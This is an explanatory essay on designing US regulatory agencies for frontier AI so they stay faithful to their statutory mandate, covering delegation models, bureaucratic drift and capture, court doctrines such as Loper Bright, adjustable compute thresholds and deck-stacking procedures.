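# Designing AI oversight agencies that stay faithful to their mandate over time

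## How a regulator comes to depart from its mandate

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature creates by statute to make and enforce rules in some field, such as medicines, aviation or banking. The statute sets out the agency's purposes, powers and limits, which together form its mandate. Legislators delegate because they have neither the time nor the knowledge to write every rule themselves. But the people who use the delegated powers may want different things from the legislators who granted them.

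Since at least the 1950s, political scientists and economists have studied how regulators depart from their mandates, mostly by looking at US federal agencies. The same problem now arises in the oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the US government's AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

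### The chain of delegation

Voters elect legislators, legislators pass a statute, an agency carries it out, and firms must comply. At each step, one party depends on another whose work it cannot fully see. Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that does it the agent. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) treats the coalition that enacted the statute as the principal and the agency as the agent. In its account, the task benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and any way of holding the agent to a promise is imperfect or takes resources.

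*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) spells out the framework's two assumptions: agencies often have different goals from politicians, and they know more. The extra knowledge does no harm when officials share the legislators' goals and work hard at them. When they don't, it helps them avoid detection in two ways. They may have hidden information, which is what the agent knows about the world and the principal does not, such as how dangerous a product is. They may also take hidden action, which is what the agent does out of the principal's sight, such as how hard it looked for the danger.

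The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained of the missing results in a letter to the department that month. The White House also had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. A legislator who hears that a new AI model has passed its tests for abilities such as mounting cyberattacks therefore cannot tell whether they were the right tests, or whether the testers ran them carefully and reported the results honestly.

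Publication would solve only part of this. Gersen points out that a legislature that lacks the expertise to make policy in a field will probably also lack the expertise to recognise when an agency has failed in it. Results are a poor guide too, because they depend partly on luck. If testers are careless but nobody ever misuses the model, their work looks as good as anyone's from the outside. A rule that punishes officials for bad outcomes will therefore punish some careful officials and spare some careless ones.

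An agent's superior knowledge is not enough by itself to produce a loss for the principal. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins lists three conditions that must all hold: the agent can act without asking first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to undo the act afterwards. Legislators can also get expertise from their own staff or from interest groups, but on this account they find it hard to judge how accurate it is.

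### Six explanations for one bad decision

An AI regulator could approve the release of a model that turns out to have the ability the legislature created the regulator to detect. At least six different causes could lead to that decision, and it would look the same from outside in each case.

The officials may have thought wide access to AI more valuable than the legislature did, and decided accordingly. This would be bureaucratic drift, in which an agency's decisions move away from what the enacting legislature wanted and towards what the agency itself wants. A regulator full of people who fear AI might equally drift towards strictness and hold back harmless models. Ellig, McLaughlin and Richards note in *Regulatory System Design* (2023) that specialists tend to overrate the importance of their own agency's mission, partly because people choose to work where they think the work matters most.

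A regulator can also move away from its original mandate because later elected politicians want something else, which is called coalitional drift. For example, a new president might care more about speed than the president who signed the statute did, and make that clear to the regulator's leaders. Legislators can anticipate this when they write the law because they know their own majority will not last.

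Capture is a lasting shift in regulation, caused by the regulated industry, that favours the industry over the public. In the example, the developer has spent years persuading the regulator to accept the developer's own tests as proof of safety. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, stress that the industry must have caused the shift. An industry may also benefit from a decision because of bureaucratic drift, coincidence or error, so anyone who alleges capture has to show that the industry intended to shift the policy and acted to shift it. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The regulator may be entirely sincere, since the standard concerns only the industry's intent.

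Mission creep is the growth of an agency's work beyond the purposes in its mandate, as when an AI agency's best testers are busy with complaints about copyright, which its statute never mentions. Gersen finds mixed evidence that agencies always try to grow, though many people have taken this for granted since the economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that bureaucrats pursue some mix of salary, reputation, power and the like. Agencies also turn work away. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco before claiming that it could.

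Turning work away can become neglect of duty when an agency has both the power and the obligation to act but doesn't. Economists call this shirking. In this case, the testers reran last year's tests because new ones were hard to build.

Finally, everybody may have done exactly what the statute required. It covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and this one, thanks to better training methods, needed less. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, give this case a simple form. They keep three things apart: the statute that a legislature passes, the policy that an agency chooses under it, and the outcome that people live with. The outcome *x* depends on the policy *p* and on the state of the world *ω*:

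*x = p + ω*

If the policy *p* stays fixed while conditions *ω* change, the outcome changes even though no official has acted. One of Callander and Krehbiel's examples is the US tax treatment of "carried interest". The rule was originally meant to encourage investment in property, but without any intervention it became the legal basis for managers of private equity and venture capital funds to pay a lower rate of tax on their fees. Callander and Krehbiel also call this drift, but "outdated mandate" is a clearer name because the agency has not changed.

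A remedy for one of the six kinds of departure can make another worse, so it helps to know which has happened. Fixed terms that shield officials from a new president also shield officials who have drifted on their own. A tightly drawn statute leaves little room for mission creep but is the first to go out of date. Callander and Krehbiel favour an agency that is free to adjust its policy as the world changes, but that freedom also makes bureaucratic drift possible. Deadlines can speed up a slow agency, though Gersen notes that unreasonable ones make bad decisions more likely. Officials who avoid developers for fear of capture lose touch with the people who know most about the models.

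### Why it is hard to correct an agency afterwards

Legislators can constrain an agency before it acts (ex ante control), through the wording of the statute, the agency's structure and the procedures it must follow, or respond after it has acted (ex post control), with hearings, budget cuts or repeal. One kind of control can partly replace the other. Gersen cites evidence that US states whose legislatures can veto agency decisions write less detailed statutes. Congress also relied on such vetoes for many years, until the Supreme Court held them unconstitutional in 1983. They survive in practice, according to McCubbins, but a binding reversal now requires a new law.

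A new law must pass every veto point, meaning every stage at which someone can block it. At the federal level, these are the House, the Senate and the president (ignoring the rare veto override). McCubbins and colleagues work out how much freedom this leaves an agency. They draw policies as points on a plane, but a line is enough to show the logic.

In this example, 0 means no AI testing and higher numbers mean stricter testing. The House prefers 4, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and each likes a policy less the further it is from that number. All three prefer 5 to no testing, so they pass a law that requires 5. The agency then applies 7. The House and the Senate want to return to 5, but the president vetoes their bill because 7 is closer to 8. The agency could settle anywhere between 4 and 8 without being overruled, because any change would make at least one of the three worse off, and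 each can block a bill.

If the agency goes further, to 9, all three agree that it has gone too far and a bill can pass. The bill will not restore the bargain of 5, because the president is only 1 away from 9 and will accept nothing below 7. The correction ends up somewhere between 7 and 8. An agency can therefore keep its policy by pleasing just one veto holder. Very lax enforcement is easier to reverse. If the agency applies anything below 3, all three prefer 5 and could agree to return to it, though they might also bargain their way to another number. If the agency does nothing at all, policy is back at 0, where it was when they first struck the deal.

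Better monitoring doesn't solve this, since everyone in the example can already see what the agency has done. The agency has changed the starting point for the next round of bargaining, which can lead to a different law. The problem grows with time, because a new policy gains supporters while the legislature deliberates. Once a regulator has allowed a model's release and businesses have built products on it, those businesses have a reason to defend the decision.

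McCubbins and colleagues use the Clean Air Act as a real case. Courts read the 1970 version as requiring the government to prevent significant deterioration of air that was still clean. On their account, the coalition behind the law had not expected this reading and could not restore its original policy, because the three veto holders no longer agreed on a substantial change. Congress instead changed the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures in 1977, requiring a fuller written record and clearer reasons for its rules. The case fits the theory well, but it is a single case, described by the same people who developed the theory, and the initial departure from the original policy came from the courts rather than the agency.

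The model also assumes that the agency and politicians deal with each other only once, though the paper acknowledges that repeated dealings allow more complicated patterns. Officials return to the same committees every year for money. McCubbins stresses that they know their programmes and careers are at risk if they go too far, so the threat of punishment can restrain them even if Congress seldom carries it out. Congress can also attach a condition to a spending bill that forbids the agency to spend money on a particular project. Ex post control is therefore weak, but far from absent.

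A president can also correct an agency more easily than Congress can, because a president can dismiss the heads of executive agencies and give them orders without anyone else's consent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a press report that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, which required no vote in Congress. McCubbins and colleagues infer that Congress will care more than the president about controls set in advance, including procedures that give chosen interests a lasting advantage. The argument has less force in a country like Britain, where the government usually commands a majority in parliament and can quickly pass a law to correct an agency, though a new government can undo the original bargain just as quickly.

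### Faithful to what?

The argument so far has assumed that the enacting legislature had a single intention, which many scholars doubt. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected that Congress is a "they" and not an "it", and Jorgensen and Shepsle begin *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* with a mock dictionary entry that defines a legislature as "a body with no head and 535 bellies". One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, in which case no option has majority support over both of the others. Members also often agree on a vague phrase because they cannot agree on a precise one. According to Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, schools of legal thought that otherwise differ widely share the premise that Congress has no actual intention on the hard questions that reach the courts.

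Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, accepts Shepsle's conclusion but rejects the argument for it. A group can have an intention that isn't the sum of its members' intentions. A company intends to settle a lawsuit if its general counsel does, even if others in the company have never heard of the case, because they have agreed to leave such decisions to the counsel. Members of Congress have not agreed to defer to a bill's sponsors in this way. Doerfler therefore treats legislative intent as a useful fiction, in which interpreters read the statute as though a single author had written it and ask what that author would have meant. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* is less sceptical. It argues that Congress does make decisions, and that "intent" is the meaning of those decisions in their legislative context.

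The two positions differ over how much a bill's history should count, but neither requires Congress to have a collective mind, and both start from what Congress decided. Daniel Carpenter similarly suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest, when trying to detect capture, is to look at statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld.

From here on, a faithful agency is one that pursues the purposes in the enacted statute, uses only the powers it grants and keeps within its limits, as a reasonable reader would understand the text. If the text leaves a real choice open, either choice is faithful, whatever the bill's sponsor hoped for. If the legislature amends the statute, the agency must follow the amended version to stay faithful. The people who struck the original bargain may rightly see the amendment as coalitional drift, but the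 agency is right to follow it. An agency is unfaithful if it follows politicians who want a different policy but have not changed the law. A faithful agency can still produce bad results, because its statute may be foolish from the start or go out of date. An outdated mandate is the legislature's failure, unless the statute gave the agency the power to adapt and officials did not use it, which is neglect.

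## How much discretion to give: expertise against control

A statute that lets officials adapt to new circumstances also lets them pursue their own aims. Legislators must therefore decide how much discretion to grant, which is the range of decisions an agency may lawfully make without new legislation. Economists usually study this choice with a simple kind of model that dates back to Bengt Holmström's work in 1984.

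### The standard model

The model uses the equation from the previous section, *x = p + ω*. For AI, the policy *p* could be how strict testing is compared with some normal level, and the state of the world *ω* could be how safe new models turn out to be on their own. A negative *ω* means that they are more dangerous than expected. The outcome *x* is then the level of safety the public ends up with. The legislature wants *x* to be 0, because a lower level is too dangerous and a higher one delays products more than the extra safety justifies.

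The shock *ω* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*R* and *R*, so *R* measures how uncertain the legislature is. The agency sees *ω* before it acts, but the legislature never does. The agency also wants a different outcome, *b*, which is positive, meaning that the agency is more cautious than the legislature. Losses grow with the square of the miss, so a miss of 4 is four times as bad as a miss of 2.

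If the legislature fixes the policy itself, its best choice is *p* = 0. Its expected loss is then the average of *ω*², which is *R*²/3.

If the legislature leaves the policy to the agency, the agency sets *p* = *b* − *ω* and gets exactly the outcome it wants. The legislature loses *b*² every time, however large *R* is.

It can do better with an upper limit on the policy, and the best limit is *R* − *b*. Most of the time the agency can still do as it likes, and the outcome is *b*. But when *ω* is below 2*b* − *R*, the agency wants a stricter policy than the limit allows and has to stop there. The outcome then falls somewhere between −*b* and *b*, which is centred on the legislature's target, and the average loss is only *b*²/3. This happens with probability *b*/*R*, so the expected loss is

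(1 − *b*/*R*) × *b*² + (*b*/*R*) × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 2*b*³/(3*R*)

The numbers below are only an illustration, with *b* = 3.

| Who decides | Expected loss | *R* = 10 | *R* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature fixes the policy | *R*²/3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| The agency decides freely | *b*² | 9 | 9 |
| The agency decides, up to *R* − *b* | *b*² − 2*b*³/(3*R*) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

When *R* is 10, the upper limit is 7. If *ω* is 2, the agency sets *p* = 1 and gets the outcome it wants, 3. If *ω* is −8, it would like to set *p* = 11 but can only go to 7, so the outcome is −1, which the legislature prefers to 3.

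Doubling the uncertainty quadruples the loss from a fixed policy but leaves the loss from free delegation at 9. Greater uncertainty therefore favours delegation, and the best upper limit rises from 7 to 17. Greater disagreement has the opposite effect. With *R* = 10 and *b* = 6, the loss from free delegation is 36, slightly more than the loss from a fixed policy, and the best limit falls to 4. Discretion up to that limit still reduces the loss to 21.6. Some discretion is better than none as long as *b* is smaller than *R*.

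Real statutes contain limits like these. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives the example of farm price supports, which officials may set anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent of parity, a benchmark price.

### What the model leaves out

The agency in the model knows the state of the world perfectly and at no cost. An AI regulator might not, because the developers hold much of the knowledge. If the agency knew no more than the legislature, it would always set *p* = *b*, and the legislature's expected loss with *R* = 10 and *b* = 3 would be 33.3 + 9 = 42.3, which is worse than under a fixed policy. Uncertainty about a subject therefore justifies discretion only if the agency can find out what the legislature cannot.

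The legislature in the model also knows which way the agency leans, but in practice a regulator might be too cautious under one president and too lax under the next. Adding a second limit covers both cases without increasing the expected loss. With *R* = 10, an agency that wants an outcome of 3 never chooses a policy below −7, so a lower limit of −7 does not affect it. That lower limit restrains an agency that wants −3 just as well as the upper limit of 7 restrains one that wants 3. A legislature worried about both can therefore let the agency choose any policy between −7 and 7, with an expected loss of 7.2 in either case.

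A more serious problem is that the upper limit restrains a cautious agency only when AI models are much more dangerous than expected. In the worst case (*ω* = −10) the outcome is −3, which is no worse than 3 in the model. Many people would consider −3 worse, since a delayed product can still come out later but some disasters are permanent. A legislature that shares this view should set both limits higher than the model's optimal values.

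The link between uncertainty and delegation is also only a tendency. The standard model lets the state of the world take any value in a range. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, allow only a finite number of states. They find that when the disagreement is moderate, more uncertainty may no longer favour delegation, and the legislature may even prefer an amateur to an expert. As the number of states grows, their results approach the standard ones.

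### What legislatures do in practice

Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress can work out the details of a policy in its committees or leave them to an agency, and on their account it does whichever helps its members more at the next election. Airline safety is a good candidate for delegation because it requires technical knowledge, and politicians get little credit for safe flights but are blamed for crashes. Congress has more reason to write tax policy itself, because members can win support by giving tax breaks to particular groups. Frontier AI resembles airline safety in most of these ways. But Epstein and O'Halloran note that failures in airline safety are easy to detect, whereas a badly designed test for dangerous AI abilities may go unnoticed for years.

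To check their theory, they measured discretion in 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992. They calculated the share of each law's main provisions that delegated authority to the executive, then reduced it according to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, expiry dates and required reports. For example, a law in which half of the provisions delegate, and which has seven of the fourteen constraints, scores 25 per cent. The average score was only 18 per cent. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, many of them on taxes, social security or the minimum wage. The law that founded NASA scored 51 per cent.

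Discretion was about 4 percentage points lower when the party opposing the president controlled at least one chamber of Congress. It was higher on complex subjects, identified mainly by how many hearings the responsible committees held. Both results fit the model, in which disagreement reduces discretion and uncertainty increases it. The average level of discretion deserves less weight, because the measure counts provisions without accounting for how much power each one carries. The authority to ban a product counts the same as the authority to design a form.

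Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes*, compare state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho and Texas both moved Medicaid towards managed care, but Idaho passed a short, vague law that left the design of the system to an agency, while Texas specified it in detail. Medicaid suited the research because, as they explain in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, sudden changes in the mid-1990s led many states to legislate on the same basic issue. Huber and Shipan measure discretion mainly by the length of the statute, reasoning that a longer one leaves officials less to decide. They also separate language about policy from language about procedure, because an official can write every report the law requires and still choose almost any policy.

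Huber and Shipan attribute differences in discretion partly to legislative capacity, meaning the time, staff and skill available to write detailed laws. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, graduate students' notes on their book, politicians grant officials less discretion when the politicians have more capacity or disagree more with the officials, and more discretion when they have other ways to control them. A vague statute is therefore not always a sign of trust. Legislators may have wanted a detailed law but been unable to write one, which is a real possibility with a subject as technical as frontier AI.

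*Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) used software that analyses grammar to count legal provisions in the laws of all 50 US states from 1900 to 2000. When a state made its civil service independent, so that politicians could no longer dismiss officials at will, the number of provisions rose by about 15 per cent. It should have fallen if legislators had trusted the new professionals more. The count includes permissions as well as prohibitions, so it measures a law's detail better than how tightly the law binds officials. Still, the result suggests that a Congress that protects an AI regulator from dismissal will be tempted to write it a more detailed statute, which will go out of date sooner.

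Legislators can also use procedures to control an agency, but these have drawbacks too. Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, argues that procedures which promote technical competence often allow the agency to drift, while procedures which promote political control produce little new technical information. For instance, if a board of political appointees had to approve every AI test, the tests would stay close to what politicians wanted, but nobody would learn more about the models. In Bawn's formal model, the best design can favour competence, control or a mixture, depending on whether legislators are more uncertain about the technical facts or about the politics. This result is theoretical, but it explains why a legislature might sensibly accept some drift in exchange for better information.

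### How courts set the outer limit

A limit in a statute has to be enforced, and in the US the courts do this. Epstein and O'Halloran note that if Congress had written into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that workplace air may contain no more than one part per million of benzene, courts would have overturned any attempt to apply a different figure. A limit is harder to enforce when its wording is unclear.

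For forty years, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, courts usually accepted an agency's reading of unclear wording in a statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may give weight to the agency's opinion. Congress can still grant discretion on purpose, by authorising an agency to define a term or by using a word such as "reasonable" that leaves room for judgement. The court then decides where the agency's authority ends and checks that the agency reached its decision by a reasoned process.

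Suppose an AI statute requires tests of "highly capable models" without defining them. Before 2024, the regulator could have chosen a sensible definition and changed it as models improved. Now a developer can ask a court for the best reading, and under *Loper Bright* a statute's meaning is fixed on the day it is enacted. A definition that suits the models of 2026 could bind the regulator for many years. If the statute instead covers "models that the agency determines by rule to be highly capable", the regulator can still update the definition. Congress now has to grant this power explicitly, because it can no longer leave a word vague and expect the agency to benefit.

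The Court had already narrowed agencies' powers in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Ballotpedia treats that decision and *Loper Bright* as part of a broader trend. Blocking the release of a frontier model would probably count as such a power, so a general duty to promote AI safety is unlikely to authorise it.

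Courts can strike down even a clear grant of authority if Congress had no right to make it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over the legislative power that the Constitution gives it. In practice, courts have required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. According to *Nondelegation as Constitutional Symbolism* (2021), the doctrine had been largely dormant for decades, and the Supreme Court had used it to strike down delegations to agencies in only two cases, both in 1935. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* explains how the Court has distinguished later statutes from the law at issue in those cases, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. Sometimes the Court found adequate standards in the newer statute, and at other times it pointed to the vast power the 1933 Act granted or to the Act's lack of required findings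 and procedures.

Opponents of broad delegation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would revive the nondelegation doctrine. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to support affordable service across the country, but had set no maximum. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It declined to require a numerical limit, reasoning that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor because the Commission may not raise more than the programme needs. The Court concluded that Congress had made its general policy and the limits of the Commission's power clear enough.

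A broadly worded AI statute can probably survive on the same grounds if it names the harms to prevent, the companies it covers and the measures the regulator may impose. But Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. A statute that gave the regulator authority over the entire industry and told it only to make AI safe would be much riskier.

Court review also changes how an agency spends its time. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an overseer that can only approve or reject new regulation and sees only part of the agency's work. A court can tell whether an agency has compiled a full record and answered objections, but it may be poor at judging the science. In the model, the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. An AI regulator might write long replies to public comments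 while its tests get worse. When review affects the agency at all, it still raises the overall quality of regulation in the model. It helps most when officials are lazy. When they have the wrong aims, it helps much less, and only if it stops them from regulating.

### Fixed rules, broad standards and adjustable thresholds

Congress could write a fixed rule for frontier AI, such as a duty to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would know in advance whether it applied to them. A captured agency could not quietly relax it, and outsiders could easily see if the agency failed to enforce it. In the delegation model, however, a fixed rule is the option whose losses grow with the square of the uncertainty. AI changes within months, and Congress may need years to agree on a new threshold.

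Supporters of a stronger nondelegation doctrine think that Congress should write more of the details anyway. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argues that it could find the time, and that delegation lets members avoid blame for hard choices. In *The Once and Future Legislature*, a study for the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, Bull (2025) examines the statutes behind two years of major regulations and also disputes the idea that Congress cannot give detailed instructions. Epstein and O'Halloran reply that a Congress bent on avoiding blame would be unlikely to write its own laws on taxes and the minimum wage. Even if Congress can write a detailed AI law, it also has to keep the law up to date, which is harder.

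Putting exact numbers in a law doesn't stop the industry from shaping it either. The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 was full of exact numbers. The legal scholars Farber and Frickey, quoted by Epstein and O'Halloran, observe that Congress largely left the industries to work them out. Frontier developers know better than anyone how much computing power their next models will use, so Congress will probably ask them if it needs a number.

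A broad standard might require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. This covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the law passed, but somebody has to decide what "reasonable" means. If the agency decides, the legislature has given it almost complete discretion, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agency is drifting from its mandate or using honest judgement, because so many decisions fit the standard. If courts decide in lawsuits, they do so only after an accident, and they know less about AI than the agency does.

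An adjustable threshold is closer to the limited discretion that does best in the model. The statute sets a starting number and lets the agency change it. The EU's AI Act (2024), for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, and it empowers the European Commission to amend that figure. If an agency can move a threshold in only one direction, as under the FRONTIER Act, a US bill of 2026, the restriction guards against an agency biased in that direction but not against one biased in the other. Limits in both directions would guard against both, for example by letting the agency raise or lower the number by up to a factor of ten without a new law.

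A computing threshold may measure the wrong thing even if the agency can adjust it freely. If better training methods or many copies working together make models more dangerous, lowering the threshold to catch one dangerous model could also catch hundreds of harmless ones. After *Loper Bright*, the statute should explicitly authorize the agency to replace the measure as well as change the number. Congress would do better to settle the questions that change slowly, such as which harms matter and what the agency may do to a developer, and leave the tests and thresholds to the agency within stated limits. A minimum testing duty that the agency cannot waive would protect against lax oversight, but Congress has to word it in terms of the dangers to test for, or it will go out of date as quickly as any other fixed rule.

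## Procedures that give chosen interests an advantage

Even when Congress lets an agency set its own tests and thresholds, it can specify whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs and who can challenge its choices in court. In articles from 1987 and 1989, McCubbins and colleagues argued that legislators use such procedures to protect the bargain behind a law. Even when legislators don't know which policy they will want, they know whose interests it should serve. They can write procedures that give those interests a lasting advantage in the agency's decisions, which political scientists call deck-stacking.

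### How deck-stacking should work

Most US agencies make rules by "notice and comment", which Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and lets anyone comment on it in writing. It then publishes the final rule with its reasons, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Courts also require the agency to answer important comments, and may strike down the rule if it doesn't. Some statutes require further steps, such as a hearing where opponents can cross-examine witnesses.

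These procedures slow the agency down, and McCubbins and colleagues think politicians want them to. When an agency has to announce its plans months ahead, people who would lose from them have time to organise and alert Congress while the old policy still stands. A president who likes a plan can veto a bill against it, but Congress can put spending bans for many such plans into one bill. A member of Congress may then give up one change they like in return for stopping several they dislike.

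Procedures also affect whose evidence counts. Drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. But for chemicals, McCubbins and colleagues wrote in 1989, the government had to prove that a product was dangerous to keep it off the market. When the facts are uncertain, the rule for chemicals helps the companies and the rule for drugs helps people worried about the product. An agency also depends less on what the industry tells it if it can pay for its own research and help poorly organised groups take part.

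Politicians should then not have to watch the agency themselves. The interests that fought over the statute have something to lose, so they pay attention and take part in each later decision, and the agency faces much the same pressures as the legislature did. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, the 1987 article points out that constituents and courts therefore share the burden of enforcement. An agency that expects a lawsuit or a complaint to Congress has a reason to avoid the decision that would provoke it. McCubbins and colleagues compare the arrangement to an autopilot. If the favoured groups change their minds, the agency changes course with them and Congress doesn't need to pass a new law. If one of the groups fades away, so does its advantage, but the politicians who cared about it will probably have lost interest too.

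Their history of the Clean Air Act contains an example. The 1970 version required car makers to guarantee pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles. Car makers were likely to insist that their own dealers do the repairs, which would have taken business from independent garages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about this. In 1976 the House proposed to cut the guarantee to 18 months or 18,000 miles and to let the EPA restore the longer one only if the FTC agreed.

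The House had formally left the question open, but the FTC had already made its view known, so the garages could expect to win without any member of Congress having to follow the matter again. The Senate kept the longer guarantee and voted 51 to 45 to reject an amendment much like the House plan. In 1977 the two chambers settled on a guarantee of two years or 24,000 miles and dropped the FTC's veto.

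Legislators clearly understood that a procedure can settle a policy. But McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that most attempts to do this in the Clean Air Act debates failed because other legislators saw what the procedures would do. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, doubts that Congress usually adds procedures for this purpose. Congress generally says that they will produce better rules, and Asimow knows of no evidence of the other motive in the history of the 1946 Act. Legislators might not disclose such a motive, so it is more useful to look at who gains from the procedures.

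### Who gains in practice

Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined how the agency responsible for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, used notice and comment to work out the details of a reform to doctors' pay. Congress meant the reform to help some doctors, while others could expect lower fees. If Congress had designed the procedure to favour the doctors it meant to help, the agency should have been most responsive to them. Instead, it was more responsive to the doctors who expected cuts. Balla concludes that some procedures do not serve as instruments of political control, but not that Congress had little influence over the agency. The study covers one reform at one agency, but the reform had clear intended winners, so any advantage the procedure gave them should have been easy to see.

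Asimow argues that notice and comment gives a law's opponents the same chance to take part as its supporters. The procedure tends to help whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes the rule, and these may be the groups that lost in Congress. If they complain, any response comes from current legislators, who may not share the aims of those who passed the law.

The best-organised groups are often businesses. Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments. Businesses sent 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 per cent, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that appears to take its figures from this study. The imbalance can be greater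 on technical subjects. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments, the kind an agency must answer to satisfy a court, and also dominated the informal meetings with officials.

Businesses may have had more influence because they supplied better evidence, rather than because officials favoured them. Either way, groups with money and information had the advantage, whether or not Congress had chosen them. Other groups can sometimes gain influence by working together. Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center in an interview that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. *Policy Influence* reports that coalitions also succeed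 more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, but those members disproportionately side with coalitions led by private interests such as business.

Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo offered a different model in *An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (1999). They treat procedures mainly as a way for politicians to learn what interest groups know. An opponent's comment may then be more useful than a supporter's, because supporters have little reason to look for mistakes in a rule. This could help explain Balla's result, since the doctors who faced cuts had the strongest reason to check the agency's figures. For AI, Congress should tilt procedures towards the public at risk if their purpose is to protect chosen interests, but if their purpose is to inform politicians, it should give developers and their critics equal access and have each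 side check the other's claims.

Advisory committees look better suited to deck-stacking, because a statute can specify who sits on them. Steven Balla and John Wright studied the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which Congress created in 1974 to advise the EPA. Five of its fifteen members must come from the general public, five from state and local water agencies, and five from private organisations with an active interest in water. Balla and Wright found that the members appointed from 1995 to 1997 broadly represented the interests that had been active in the debate over the law.

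*Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) objects that categories like these barely constrain the agency head who picks the members. One appointee, apparently representing the general public, was a senior executive at an iron manufacturer that had faced several criminal prosecutions for environmental offences. The article also uses campaign donations to estimate the political views of more than a thousand randomly chosen members of advisory committees. Their views tended to match the party of the current president, not the Congress that had created the committee. Agency heads were also more likely to set up policy committees when their civil servants leaned the other way politically. A reserved seat therefore protects the original bargain only if the agency head can't freely choose who fills it.

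### Procedures written by an agency's opponents

A law's supporters rarely write all of its procedures. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that opponents who cannot block an agency's creation will bargain for one that works badly. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, they ask for opportunities to appeal and delay, "objective" assessments of each decision's effects, and a structure that lets politicians interfere. Because the supporters know they may lose power later, they add rigid rules and protections that they would never choose on technical grounds. Presidents then add their own layer of control. In Moe's account of the federal workplace safety agency, unions imposed awkward mechanisms to force it to act, and business imposed a fragmented structure.

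The Consumer Product Safety Commission is another of Moe's cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that the commission must usually defer to voluntary standards that industry has largely written. The commission can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and a company can then challenge the order. These provisions fit Moe's argument but don't prove it, because Congress may have sincerely believed that manufacturers knew their products best. Asimow similarly regards some elaborate rulemaking procedures as consolation prizes for the losing side, which hopes they will tie the agency up.

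To tell whether a procedure is a safeguard or a way to sabotage the agency, legislators should ask who benefits while the agency is deciding. Every extra hearing helps a developer that can keep selling its AI model until the regulator has finished, but if the developer must wait for approval, delay costs it money and it will press for a faster process.

### Deadlines

A deadline favours whoever is waiting for the decision. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies to speed up its reviews, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. No law forced the FDA to meet them, but Congress had to renew the fees periodically and looked at how often the agency met its deadlines.

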